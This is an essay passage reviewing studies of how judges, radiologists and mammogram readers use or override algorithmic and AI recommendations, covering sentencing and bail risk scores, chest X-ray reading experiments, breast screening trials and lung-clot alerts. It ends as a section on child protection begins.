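Sentencing judges can claim much more plausibly than bail judges that they are pursuing legitimate goals that a risk score leaves out. Virginia introduced risk assessment in felony sentencing statewide in 2002, and *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines how judges used it.

Judges responded to the scores. In a 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac report that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones. But they found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and in the published version they report no detectable fall in incarceration either.

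This was partly because judges systematically went easier on young defendants than the scores suggested, according to the earlier version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so a tool that predicts reoffending gives them higher risk scores. But many judges see youth as a reason for mercy, because they think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing.

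Even so, young defendants seem to have fared worse under the tool. The Washington Informer, reporting on an earlier version of the study, wrote that defendants under 23 were 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated after the tool was introduced, and that their sentences were 12% longer than those of older defendants. The judges' leniency offset only part of the scores' effect.

Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. Fewer people would have gone to prison or jail, but young defendants would have received longer sentences. The overrides therefore did harm if the only goal is to reduce incarceration, but someone who thinks courts should punish young people less might accept more incarceration overall.

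The simulation doesn't show which of them is right, but it suggests that there are better options than full discretion or none. If leniency toward young defendants is a legitimate goal, a legislature could adjust the recommendations for age and then ask judges to follow them more closely. That would keep the leniency while preventing overrides made for worse reasons.

### The Dane County trial

The randomised trial in Dane County provides the best evidence on whether showing judges a score improves their decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues published an interim analysis in 2025 that covers about 40% of the trial's cases, and they present it as an illustration of their method rather than a final result.

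The score made no detectable difference to the quality of the judge's decisions. The judge made about the same number of errors with or without it, counting both needless bail and the release of people who went on to misbehave. The judge agreed with the recommendation more often after seeing it, but the changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out.

| Recommendation and decision | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
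|---|---|---|
| Both release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Recommendation is cash bail, judge releases | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Recommendation is release, judge sets cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

The table also shows that the judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, while the algorithm recommended it in more than a third. Most overrides were therefore lenient.

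Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following every recommendation would have imposed bail needlessly more often than the judge did. The difference was particularly clear for non-white defendants. The number of people who misbehaved after release generally did not differ significantly.

Whether the algorithm is worse overall depends on how much harm each type of error does, so the researchers tried a range of weights. When the outcome was any new crime, the judge deciding without the score clearly did better if needless bail was counted as at least 1.78 times as harmful as a bad release. When the outcome was new violent crime, the judge did better even if needless bail was counted as only about a third as harmful. The algorithm did not clearly do better than the judge at any weight between 0.01 and 100. The results were similar when the researchers compared the algorithm with the judge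 who had seen the score.

So the judge was right, on the whole, to keep overriding the recommendations, even though seeing them hadn't improved the judge's decisions. This looks like the opposite of the result in the mid-Atlantic city because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues had the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, which tests how well it ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations as given, including a cutoff that called for bail much more often than the judge thought necessary.

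That cutoff matters a great deal when the outcome is rare. Only about 5% of defendants in Dane County committed a new violent crime. If bail is necessary only for them, a rule that sets it for 35% of defendants is wrong about at least 30 in every 100, while a judge who sets it for 25% can be wrong about as few as 20. The algorithm could therefore rank defendants better than the judge and still make more errors. A cutoff that recommended bail for fewer defendants might have removed much of the judge's advantage.

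The researchers looked for a better way to combine the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations. With new crime as the outcome, the best rule they found was to follow the recommendation only when both main risk scores were fairly high and the tool also warned of violence. The guaranteed improvement over the judge alone was only 0.4 percentage points.

In a further test, a language model, Llama 3, made the decisions from the same facts about each defendant. It set unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. Llama 3 was far weaker than the models of 2026 and had only the information the risk tool had, so this result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with a full case file.

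*Man and machine*, a review of the wider literature, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The effect in Kentucky was larger, perhaps because the recommendation there was part of a new state law that called for much more leniency than judges had been showing. In Dane County, the score gave the judge more information but little reason to decide differently.

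The Dane County team has since questioned whether risk is the right thing to predict, because a high score doesn't mean that intervening would help. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of missing court. The first would almost certainly turn up if he had money at stake. The second misses appointments because of an untreated illness, and having money at stake wouldn't change that. Bail makes sense only for the first, even though they get the same score.

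*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes scores that take into account what would happen under each possible decision and how good or bad each result would be. Applying these scores to the Dane County trial led to substantively different conclusions about which policies work best.

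## What radiologists do with AI predictions in reading experiments

A reader study avoids the missing outcomes that make judges' overrides hard to evaluate. Agarwal and colleagues ran one with professional radiologists. The X-rays came from real patients the hospital had already seen, so the radiologists' decisions didn't affect anyone's care.

### Four ways to read an X-ray

Most of the 227 radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 were on the staff of a Vietnamese hospital group. They read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. They saw each X-ray by itself, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both.

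The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and used only the image. Radiologists who saw the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results) therefore had information the AI lacked. This history can matter a great deal when interpreting an X-ray. For example, a cloudy area may be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is likely if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

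For each possible finding, radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai supplied the reference answers. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%.

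Most of the radiologists never saw the same patient twice. The Vietnamese group read 60 patients' X-rays in all four ways, with at least two weeks between repeats, so that the researchers could compare each radiologist's readings of the same X-ray with and without the AI. Another 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then with it. Some participants, chosen at random, could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but the bonus made no detectable difference. The participants were also about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed these patients, so they were probably trying.

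### Closer to the AI but no more accurate

Agarwal and colleagues measure accuracy partly by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's predictions with the radiologists' own would have reached 0.88, so the radiologists knew some things that the AI's predictions left out.

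Seeing the AI's predictions moved radiologists' probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's, but it didn't reduce their average error, the gap between their probability and the reference answer. That error was about 23 percentage points when they saw neither the AI's predictions nor the patient's clinical history. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a reduction of more than a few per cent from the AI. Seeing the clinical history reduced the error by 4.0%.

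The average effect was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists who saw the AI's prediction did better than those who didn't when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but worse when its prediction was in the middle of the range. The AI also helped on X-rays where the radiologist would otherwise have been unsure, and did harm where the radiologist would have been confident that nothing was there.

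The losses are surprising. A vague prediction shouldn't help much, but a radiologist who used it properly would never do worse for seeing it, since she could always keep her original estimate.

The AI's lead over the radiologists depends on whose opinion counts as correct. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the five specialists with the consensus of the other participants, the AI did better than only 43% of the radiologists. Participants may share habits that the specialists don't have, in which case scoring them against each other overstates their accuracy, but it's hard to be sure which standard is closer to the truth. The lack of benefit from seeing the AI's predictions depends less on the standard. Across the alternative standards, the effect on error when radiologists had no clinical history ranged from a decrease of about 3% to an increase of about 9%.

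### Counting the same evidence twice

To explain the losses, Agarwal and colleagues model how a radiologist revises her estimate. The model uses odds, which are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it's absent, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Let $h$ be her probability before she sees the AI's prediction and $p$ her probability afterwards. Let $L$ be the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times likelier its prediction is if the finding is present than if it's absent. Then

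$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\log L + d\,\log\frac{h}{1-h}.$$

Here $b$ is the weight the radiologist gives the AI and $d$ is the weight she gives her own reading. Someone who reasons perfectly has $b = d = 1$. Automation neglect means $b$ is smaller than $d$, and automation bias means $b$ is larger.

Even with the right weights, a radiologist can get $L$ wrong by counting the same evidence twice, because her own assessment and the AI's prediction both draw on the same X-ray. $L$ should measure only what the prediction adds to what she already knows.

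Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a cloudy patch and puts the probability at 30%. The AI predicts 20%, based on the same patch plus fine detail that she can't make out. Because the prediction already accounts for everything she saw, she should lower her estimate to 20%.

If she treats the AI's 20% prediction as separate evidence, she compares it with the 10% that applies to all patients instead of with her own 30%. Going from 10% to 20% raises the odds from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. She multiplies her own odds of 3/7 by 2.25, which raises her estimate to 49% even though the AI's prediction was lower than hers.

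The table shows what the radiologist concludes when she makes different mistakes. It uses Agarwal and colleagues' estimated weight of 0.26 for the AI's evidence and, for simplicity, full weight for her own reading.

| How she uses the AI's prediction | Weight on the AI ($b$) | Her final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 30% |
| Uses it correctly | 1 | 20% |
| Neglect only | 0.26 | 27% |
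| Double counting only | 1 | 49% |
| Neglect and double counting | 0.26 | 35% |

The typical radiologist in the experiment made recommendations as if a false alarm were half as bad as a miss, which makes follow-up worthwhile when the probability of disease is above one third. The radiologist in the example would rightly have ordered no follow-up for this patient if she had never seen the AI's prediction, but after seeing it she makes both mistakes and orders a needless one.

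Neglect alone can't do this. It moves her from 30% towards 20% and stops short. If that move is enough to carry her across the threshold for follow-up, the correct estimate lies further in the same direction, so it must be across the threshold as well. Every decision she changes is therefore one that a perfect reasoner would have changed too. Double counting can send her the wrong way, and then giving the AI little weight only limits the damage. (Giving the AI too much weight can also do harm, because she may overshoot.)

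The guarantee about neglect holds only if $d$ is exactly 1, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate $d$ at 0.88. But when they fitted a version of the model with neglect and no double counting, it predicted that the AI would help across the whole range of the AI's predictions. Only the version with double counting reproduced the losses in the middle of that range.

The researchers then sorted the readings by how double counting should affect the radiologist's assessment. In 22.5% of readings, it should move her away from the correct answer, and there the AI raised her average error by 4.2 percentage points. In 25.1%, it should move her toward the correct answer without overshooting, and her error fell by 9.5 points. In the rest, it should move her toward the correct answer but might overshoot, and her error rose by 3.2 points. The weighted average of these three effects is close to zero, consistent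 with the flat overall average.

The evidence for double counting seems stronger than the evidence for neglect. Some radiologists give probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. When the researchers corrected for this, the estimated weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading, which leaves almost no neglect, but the model with double counting still fitted best. Both findings rely on a statistical estimate of what a perfect reasoner would have concluded from each X-ray, and the researchers did not register these tests in advance.

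### Who should read which X-ray

If radiologists can't be taught to avoid these mistakes, a hospital could try to work around them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI should decide at each level of the AI's prediction. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 a patient and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis.

When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its predictions improved the radiologists' readings, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than it did, and they read more accurately without its prediction than with it. The best rule therefore sends most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI would decide almost every case if a miss cost less than $100. Radiologists would decide at most 51% of the cases however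 much a miss cost, and they would read most of those without the AI.

This rule leaves very little room for overrides, because whoever makes the decision rarely sees a recommendation. That supports withholding predictions that radiologists would misuse, but it doesn't count against human judgment, since radiologists would have complete authority over the cases where they add the most. If they combined the evidence correctly, far more cases would go to radiologists assisted by the AI.

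The rule would be awkward to apply, though. It covers one finding at a time, and a radiologist who opens an X-ray to check the heart will look at the lungs too, so having the AI assess the lungs may save no time. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they were getting only the hard cases. Agarwal and colleagues leave both problems to later work.

### Which radiologists benefit

In the main analysis, 48% of the radiologists improved on average with the AI. A hospital could give the AI only to such radiologists if it could identify them. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which of 140 participants would benefit, using all 15 findings for which the AI made predictions. Neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest imaging, nor having used AI tools before predicted who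 would benefit.

Yu and colleagues also found no reliable evidence that weaker radiologists gain the most, and they show how easily a study can find this pattern by mistake. A radiologist who happens to misread an X-ray will probably do better on it next time, with or without help. If researchers use the bad reading to measure both her skill and her improvement, she will look like a weak radiologist whom the AI helped. Yu and colleagues found a strong but spurious link when they measured skill and improvement on the same patients, and it was no longer statistically significant when they used a different set of patients for each.

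Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data for all 227 radiologists, scoring each reading as a yes or a no. By that measure, accuracy rose slightly with the AI, from 90.1% to 90.6%. He also found more of a pattern in who gained. Radiologists gained more if they were less accurate to begin with and if their confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, which makes sense because a radiologist who knows she is often wrong has reason to take advice. But the link with initial accuracy was clear only when he considered the two factors together. The pattern was also weaker in some parts of the experiment, and the link with confidence wasn't statistically significant when measured in two other ways. Testing each radiologist with the AI on a sample of local patients, as Yu and colleagues advise, still looks safer than guessing from her record whether she will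 benefit.

The AI's accuracy affected radiologists' errors more than any characteristic of the radiologists that Yu and colleagues measured. Radiologists' errors shrank by 0.7 percentage points on average when the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the experts' probability, but grew by 17 points when it was more than 80 points off. Such large AI mistakes were very rare, but radiologists evidently didn't recognise them reliably, even though overriding the AI is most valuable in those cases.

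### Cancers that the AI didn't mark

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment to test what happens when the AI is wrong much more often. Ten readers from England's breast screening service examined 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes.

The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They read every case unaided, then read it again six weeks later with commercial software that marks suspicious areas and scores them from 0 to 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the software was wrong in nearly half of them, missing the cancer in 14 and raising a false alarm in another 14.

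On the cancers that the software missed, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it, or from 10 of the 14 cancers to five or six. To catch one of these cancers, a reader had to override the software, which had not marked the right place.

On the software's false alarms, readers' median specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39% with its help. One possible reason for this surprising improvement is that the software sometimes gave its marks low scores, which may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software's marks scored only 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when reading alone, but only two did with the software.

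Readers may also have become more reluctant to call women back in the second round, whatever the software showed. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. But the typical reader called back two or three fewer of the 14 healthy women, compared with four or five fewer of the 14 women with cancer, so general reluctance probably explains only part of the fall in sensitivity.

The eye-tracking suggests that readers may also have missed cancers because they searched less when using the software. On the cancers the software missed, their eyes settled on 0.44 points a second with the software and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as attributing the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". The difference is small, and it doesn't prove that reduced search caused the misses. If it did, the AI was doing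 harm that the belief-updating model leaves out, because that model takes the radiologist's own evidence as given and describes only how she combines it with the AI's. The AI may have left her with less evidence of her own, much as Dell'Acqua's model of inattentive recruiters would predict.

In another mammography experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. Narrowing the search this way can help, but it can also hurt when the AI fails to mark the right places, so the overall effect depends on how often the AI misses.

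For example, suppose that an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and that readers would catch 7 of those 10 alone but only 4 with the AI. Readers would then find more cancers overall with the AI only if it helped them catch more than three extra among the other 90. A good system might well do that. Taib and colleagues' experiment can't show whether their system did, because they selected so many cases the software had gotten wrong.

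In the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, Yu and colleagues found that predictions that were too high did more harm than predictions that were too low by the same amount. This may be because the radiologists' own probabilities already tended to be too high. They averaged 23% for the two main findings, which the specialists judged present in about 15% of cases, so a prediction that was too low would often have moved the radiologists closer to the specialists' judgment. The displays also differed. CheXpert gave a number for every finding, while the mammography software marked places to look, and a missing mark may affect a reader's search in a way that a low number doesn't.

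Changing the display may make radiologists less likely to follow misleading AI recommendations. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms and the researchers secretly altered 30% of the AI's recommendations. When the radiologists saw an altered recommendation before reading the mammogram, they followed it 36% of the time. That rate fell to 18% when a heatmap showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI. The heatmaps came in the last of three rounds, so practice may explain part of the drop.

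In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, who led that experiment, advises radiologists to form their own reading before they look at the AI's. His results only weakly support this advice, because radiologists who saw the altered recommendation after making their own reading still switched to the wrong answer 34% of the time.

### An older model and an unfamiliar tool

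CheXpert dates from 2019 and used only the X-ray image. A newer system that also used the doctor's notes and lab results would have much of the information that only the radiologists had in this experiment. Double counting could also get worse, because the AI and the radiologist would both be using the clinical history as well as the X-ray.

The radiologists also had little time to get to know the tool. They saw 50 example predictions before they started, and most then assessed about 60 patients, half of them with the AI. Yu and colleagues couldn't tell whether anyone got better at using it. According to Hall, the mammography readers had little experience of working with AI either. Familiarity can change behaviour. In a hospital system that used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs, radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year (Goldsmith-Pinkham,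 2026, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*).

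## Overruling AI in breast screening and hospital scans

Each radiologist in the chest X-ray experiment decided alone, but breast screening programmes in Britain and much of Europe have two people read every mammogram. Two readers catch more cancers than one but also raise more false alarms, so the programmes add a step to decide which women to call back for tests. In Britain this step is called *arbitration*, and elsewhere it is usually a consensus discussion. Some English centres arbitrate only when the two readers disagree, while others arbitrate every case that either reader wants to recall. If an AI replaces one reader, people accept or override its recommendations during arbitration.

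### Ninety-three overruled cancers

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI recommendations fare at arbitration, using past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. The human arm kept the original decisions of both readers, and the AI arm replaced the second reader's decision with that of Google's mammography AI. When a centre's rules called for arbitration, two of 22 accredited readers reviewed the case together and decided. There were 8,732 arbitrations across the two arms.

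The arbitrators saw the mammogram, the woman's previous one if she had one, and the first reader's notes. In the AI arm they also saw boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas, but no score for how suspicious each area was.

The study used real arbitrators in a simulated arbitration. The women had been screened years earlier, so nothing in the study affected their care. Readers might be more cautious about dismissing a flag when a patient is waiting for the answer. The delay also meant that Warren and colleagues knew which women had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months, so they could count *interval cancers*, which come to light between screening rounds, and cancers found at the next round three years later. They also knew what happened to women whom the AI flagged for recall but the arbitrators cleared, which largely avoids the selective labels problem.

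| | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and AI, before arbitration | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100.0% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

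The "before" columns count a woman as recalled if either reader wanted to recall her. At that stage, the person and the AI had flagged about 124 of the 371 interval and next-round cancers, while the two human readers had flagged about 51. After arbitration, the totals were 31 and 21. The arbitrators eliminated most of the AI's advantage, along with most of its false alarms.

They overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Eighty of these women had interval or next-round cancers, which the original screening had also missed.

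Some of these overrides were reasonable. Experts had marked the true location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those the AI's boxes were in the wrong place. An arbitrator who sees normal tissue inside a box and dismisses the flag has judged that tissue correctly. Recalling the woman might not have helped, since the follow-up tests would have started from the wrong spot. The AI gets credit for these cases only because it was scored on whether it flagged the right woman, wherever it drew the boxes.

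In another 20 cases the AI marked the cancer but also marked other areas, and in four it found one of a woman's cancers and missed another. In the remaining 24, it marked only the cancer. Even in those cases, the arbitrators sometimes had information the AI lacked, because this AI doesn't use earlier mammograms. Three-quarters of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram, compared with about half of all the women in the AI arm who went to arbitration. A spot that hasn't changed in three years is usually harmless, so clearing a woman with such a spot can be a sensible decision even if she turns out to have cancer.

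### How many false alarms is a cancer worth?

The AI also recalled 3,124 women who didn't have cancer, and the arbitrators cleared 2,307 of them. Including the 93 cancers, the arbitrators overrode the AI 2,400 times, and the AI was wrong in 96% of those cases. The overrides easily pass the simple break-even rule, but missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm. The overrides avoided about 25 false alarms for each cancer missed (2,307 ÷ 93), so they did more good than harm only if a missed cancer is less than 25 times as bad as a needless recall. If the 36 wrongly located cancers don't count as losses, the figure rises to about 40.

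Reasonable people could weigh those numbers differently. A needless recall means some anxious days and perhaps a biopsy, while a missed cancer may grow for up to three more years.

The final result still matched that of two human readers. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it, and specificity was nearly identical. Sensitivity looks low because the count includes cancers that appeared years later. The AI differed from a second human reader mostly on cancers that people find hard to see, and people decided those cases in arbitration. Both arms detected about 92% of the cancers that people had originally been able to see. The screening centres would have saved an estimated 40% of reading time, even with about 50% more arbitrations, but they wouldn't have found cancers noticeably earlier.

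Neither arm shows what the AI would have done alone. A companion paper, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), reports that the AI alone flagged 61% of the women with cancer at the same two centres. Combined with Warren and colleagues' counts, this implies that following every AI recommendation would have meant recalling roughly 85 more women with cancer and 1,700 more without it than the person, the AI and the arbitrators did together. That is about 20 extra false alarms for each extra woman with cancer recalled. The 85 overstates the AI's performance because it includes cases where the AI flagged the wrong place.

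The benchmark also depends on the AI's cutoff staying suitable. When Kelly and colleagues ran the AI silently alongside normal screening in London in 2023, it flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the human first readers. The researchers had set the cutoff using data from 2016, and the newer mammograms differed enough to make it unsuitable. They raised it after about two weeks, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. If the AI had been making the recall decisions, only human overrides could have prevented the needless recalls until someone fixed the cutoff.

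### Does it matter who raised the flag?

Arbitrators may treat an AI's flag differently from a colleague's. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues looked for this difference in live screening of 54,991 women in Sweden. Two radiologists and an AI each read every mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged it, a consensus discussion decided whether to recall the woman.

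| Who flagged the mammogram | Mammograms | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 14.2% | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 19 (22%) |
| Two radiologists | 629 | 57.2% | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 61 (25.0%) |
| AI and both radiologists | 484 | 82.6% | 137 (34.2%) |

The panel recalled 57.2% of women flagged by two radiologists but only 38.6% of those flagged by one radiologist and the AI. Yet among the women it recalled, those flagged by a radiologist and the AI were ten times as likely to have cancer.

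The numbers don't establish that the panel wrongly dismissed hundreds of good AI flags. The 61 cancers may have been the ones with visible signs, and the 388 women whom the panel cleared may have had very few cancers. Nobody tested those women, so their outcomes were missing at the time of the analysis. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers planned to check for interval cancers later. They also acknowledged that AI-flagged mammograms may show signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, in which case a low recall rate needn't mean that radiologists mistrust the AI.

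The evidence is clearer for overrides in the other direction, when the panel recalled women whose mammograms had been flagged by two radiologists but not by the AI. The panel did this 360 times and found 9 cancers, or 39 false alarms per cancer. According to the commentary *AI for mammography screening*, the AI's findings informed all the consensus discussions, so the panel could have taken the missing flag into account. Anyone who defends the London overrides on the grounds that finding one more cancer doesn't justify 25 false alarms should object to these recalls.

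*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports a similar pattern on a larger scale in Germany's screening programme. It covers 260,739 women whose radiologists used an AI that labelled some scans normal and issued "safety net" alerts about suspicious ones. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw. This led to 541 recalls, of which more than a third found cancer (204 cases). Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women whose scans the AI had labelled normal, and about 1% of those recalls found cancer (20 cases).

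In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested whether radiologists overrule an AI more readily than they overrule each other. Four radiologists reviewed marks made by either an AI or a fellow radiologist on mammograms from 220 women, and the researchers told them the source for half of the cases. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the reviewer overturned it were about twice as high if it came from the AI.

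Suspicion is only one explanation, because some of the AI's mistakes were easy to spot. Many of its false alarms were harmless calcium deposits, and reviewers dismissed 63% of the ones caused by larger deposits. But knowing the source did help reviewers, who corrected 19.1% of first readers' errors when they knew who or what had made the marks and 13.6% when they didn't. They also dismissed 13 of the AI's correct findings.

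People sometimes catch what an AI misses. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI to the usual two readers for 15,356 women in Germany. Ten of the 115 cancers were found only because of the AI, and the nine invasive ones were all of a type that tends to grow slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, four of which were triple-negative, an aggressive type.

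The consensus meeting dismissed 799 of the AI's 1,223 flags. Lehnen and colleagues counted a woman as cancer-free if the meeting recommended no further tests, so none of these dismissals could appear as a mistake in the results. Only later follow-up could show how many of the 799 were errors.

### Five years of flagged lung clots

Only one of the 22 London arbitrators had used AI before the study, while radiologists in a large US hospital system have had much longer to get used to an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis tracked 117,063 scans there from 2012 to 2024, about half of them from before the hospitals adopted the AI. The radiologist still makes the diagnosis, but when the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious area.

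Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it found one. The share of its positive findings that they rejected fell from 30% to 12% by the second year, then roughly levelled off.

The fall could be due to learning. Radiologists see how some flagged patients turn out, and if the AI keeps being right, they should reject fewer of its flags. It could also be due to automation bias, with radiologists gradually checking less and deferring more. Goldsmith-Pinkham and his colleagues mention a third possibility, that hospitals give radiologists reasons to go along with the AI, since dismissing a flagged clot that turns out to be real could expose them to a lawsuit.

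The rejection rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because that depends on how many flags are false. If 10 in every 100 are false, a radiologist who rejects 30 is dismissing at least 20 real clots, and cutting rejections to 12 is probably an improvement. If 30 are false, the radiologists may have been rejecting roughly the right ones at first, and by the second year they were accepting at least 18 false alarms in every 100 flags.

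The rate at which radiologists accepted the AI's findings also doesn't show how carefully they looked. The system recorded how often they hovered over the image that had triggered an alert. One group hovered for about 8% of alerts and another for about 45%, yet both accepted 81% of the AI's positive findings. A third group, which hovered for 26%, accepted 91%. The radiologists who hovered least may have been ignoring the alerts, and those who hovered most may have been finding fault with them, but the researchers can't tell for sure.

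Some patients on whom the radiologist and the AI had disagreed had another scan within 30 days. When the radiologist had rejected the AI's flag, the two agreed on the second scan that there was no clot in 65% of cases and that there was one in 31%. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't flagged, they agreed on no clot in 54% of cases and on a clot in 15%. In the other 31%, the radiologist again diagnosed a clot that the AI didn't flag.

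These figures can't show who was right the first time. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan, presumably those their doctors were worried about. The percentages are consistent with as few as 26 rescanned patients whose AI flag the radiologist had rejected. Clots can also form or dissolve between scans. A patient whose radiologist diagnosed a clot would normally get blood thinners, so a clear scan three weeks later may mean that the treatment worked. A patient whose flag the radiologist correctly rejected might develop a clot afterwards. The second scan was also read only by a radiologist and the AI, so it isn't an independent check.

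Death rates were roughly unchanged after the AI was introduced, but they are far too insensitive to show whether the overrides helped or harmed patients. Radiologists rejected the AI's positive finding in only 1.7% of scans. If a third of those patients really had clots, and going untreated raised their risk of dying by 20 percentage points, the 30-day death rate among all scanned patients would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, from around 5%.

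Some radiologists still reject half of the AI's positive findings, while others accept nearly all of them. The researchers plan to compare these radiologists' results, which may be a better test because patients are assigned to radiologists almost at random.

### The missing arm in the MASAI trial

The strongest evidence that AI improves breast screening comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. The AI scored each mammogram's risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. According to Lund University, the AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

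*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, while specificity was 98.5% in both. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Radiologists also had 44% less screen reading to do, according to interim results reported in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

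This trial is excellent evidence of augmentation, but it doesn't test discretion, because radiologists made the final decision in both groups and there was no third group in which the AI alone decided whom to recall. Radiologists could have found the extra cancers by following the AI's marks, giving more attention to the riskiest scans, or overriding the AI correctly. Bad overrides may also have reduced the number of cancers found, including overrides caused by the errors in combining evidence that Agarwal and colleagues found.

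The German trial of a third reader gives some idea of how an AI-only group would perform, since the manufacturer told Lehnen and colleagues that their version of the software used the same algorithm as MASAI's. The AI gave its highest risk score to 8% of women, including 89% of those with a diagnosed cancer. Recalling all the women with that score would have produced false alarms for about 7% of women without cancer, compared with 1.5% in MASAI. A fair AI-only group would need a cutoff strict enough to bring false alarms down to 1.5%. If the AI then detected fewer than 80.5% of cancers, the radiologists' discretion would have been worth keeping.

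## Child protection, student advising and other public services

American child protection agencies get about four million calls a year and can't investigate every family, so workers decide within minutes which ones to visit. Workers and algorithms use different evidence for this decision, unlike in radiology, where doctors and screening software look for disease in the same image. An algorithm can summarise a family's past contact with the authorities, while the workers know what a caller has just reported about the child.

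### A trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children in about 2,800 reported families. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers reviewed the latest reports and agreed on a response to each. They sent an investigator to roughly 30% of families.

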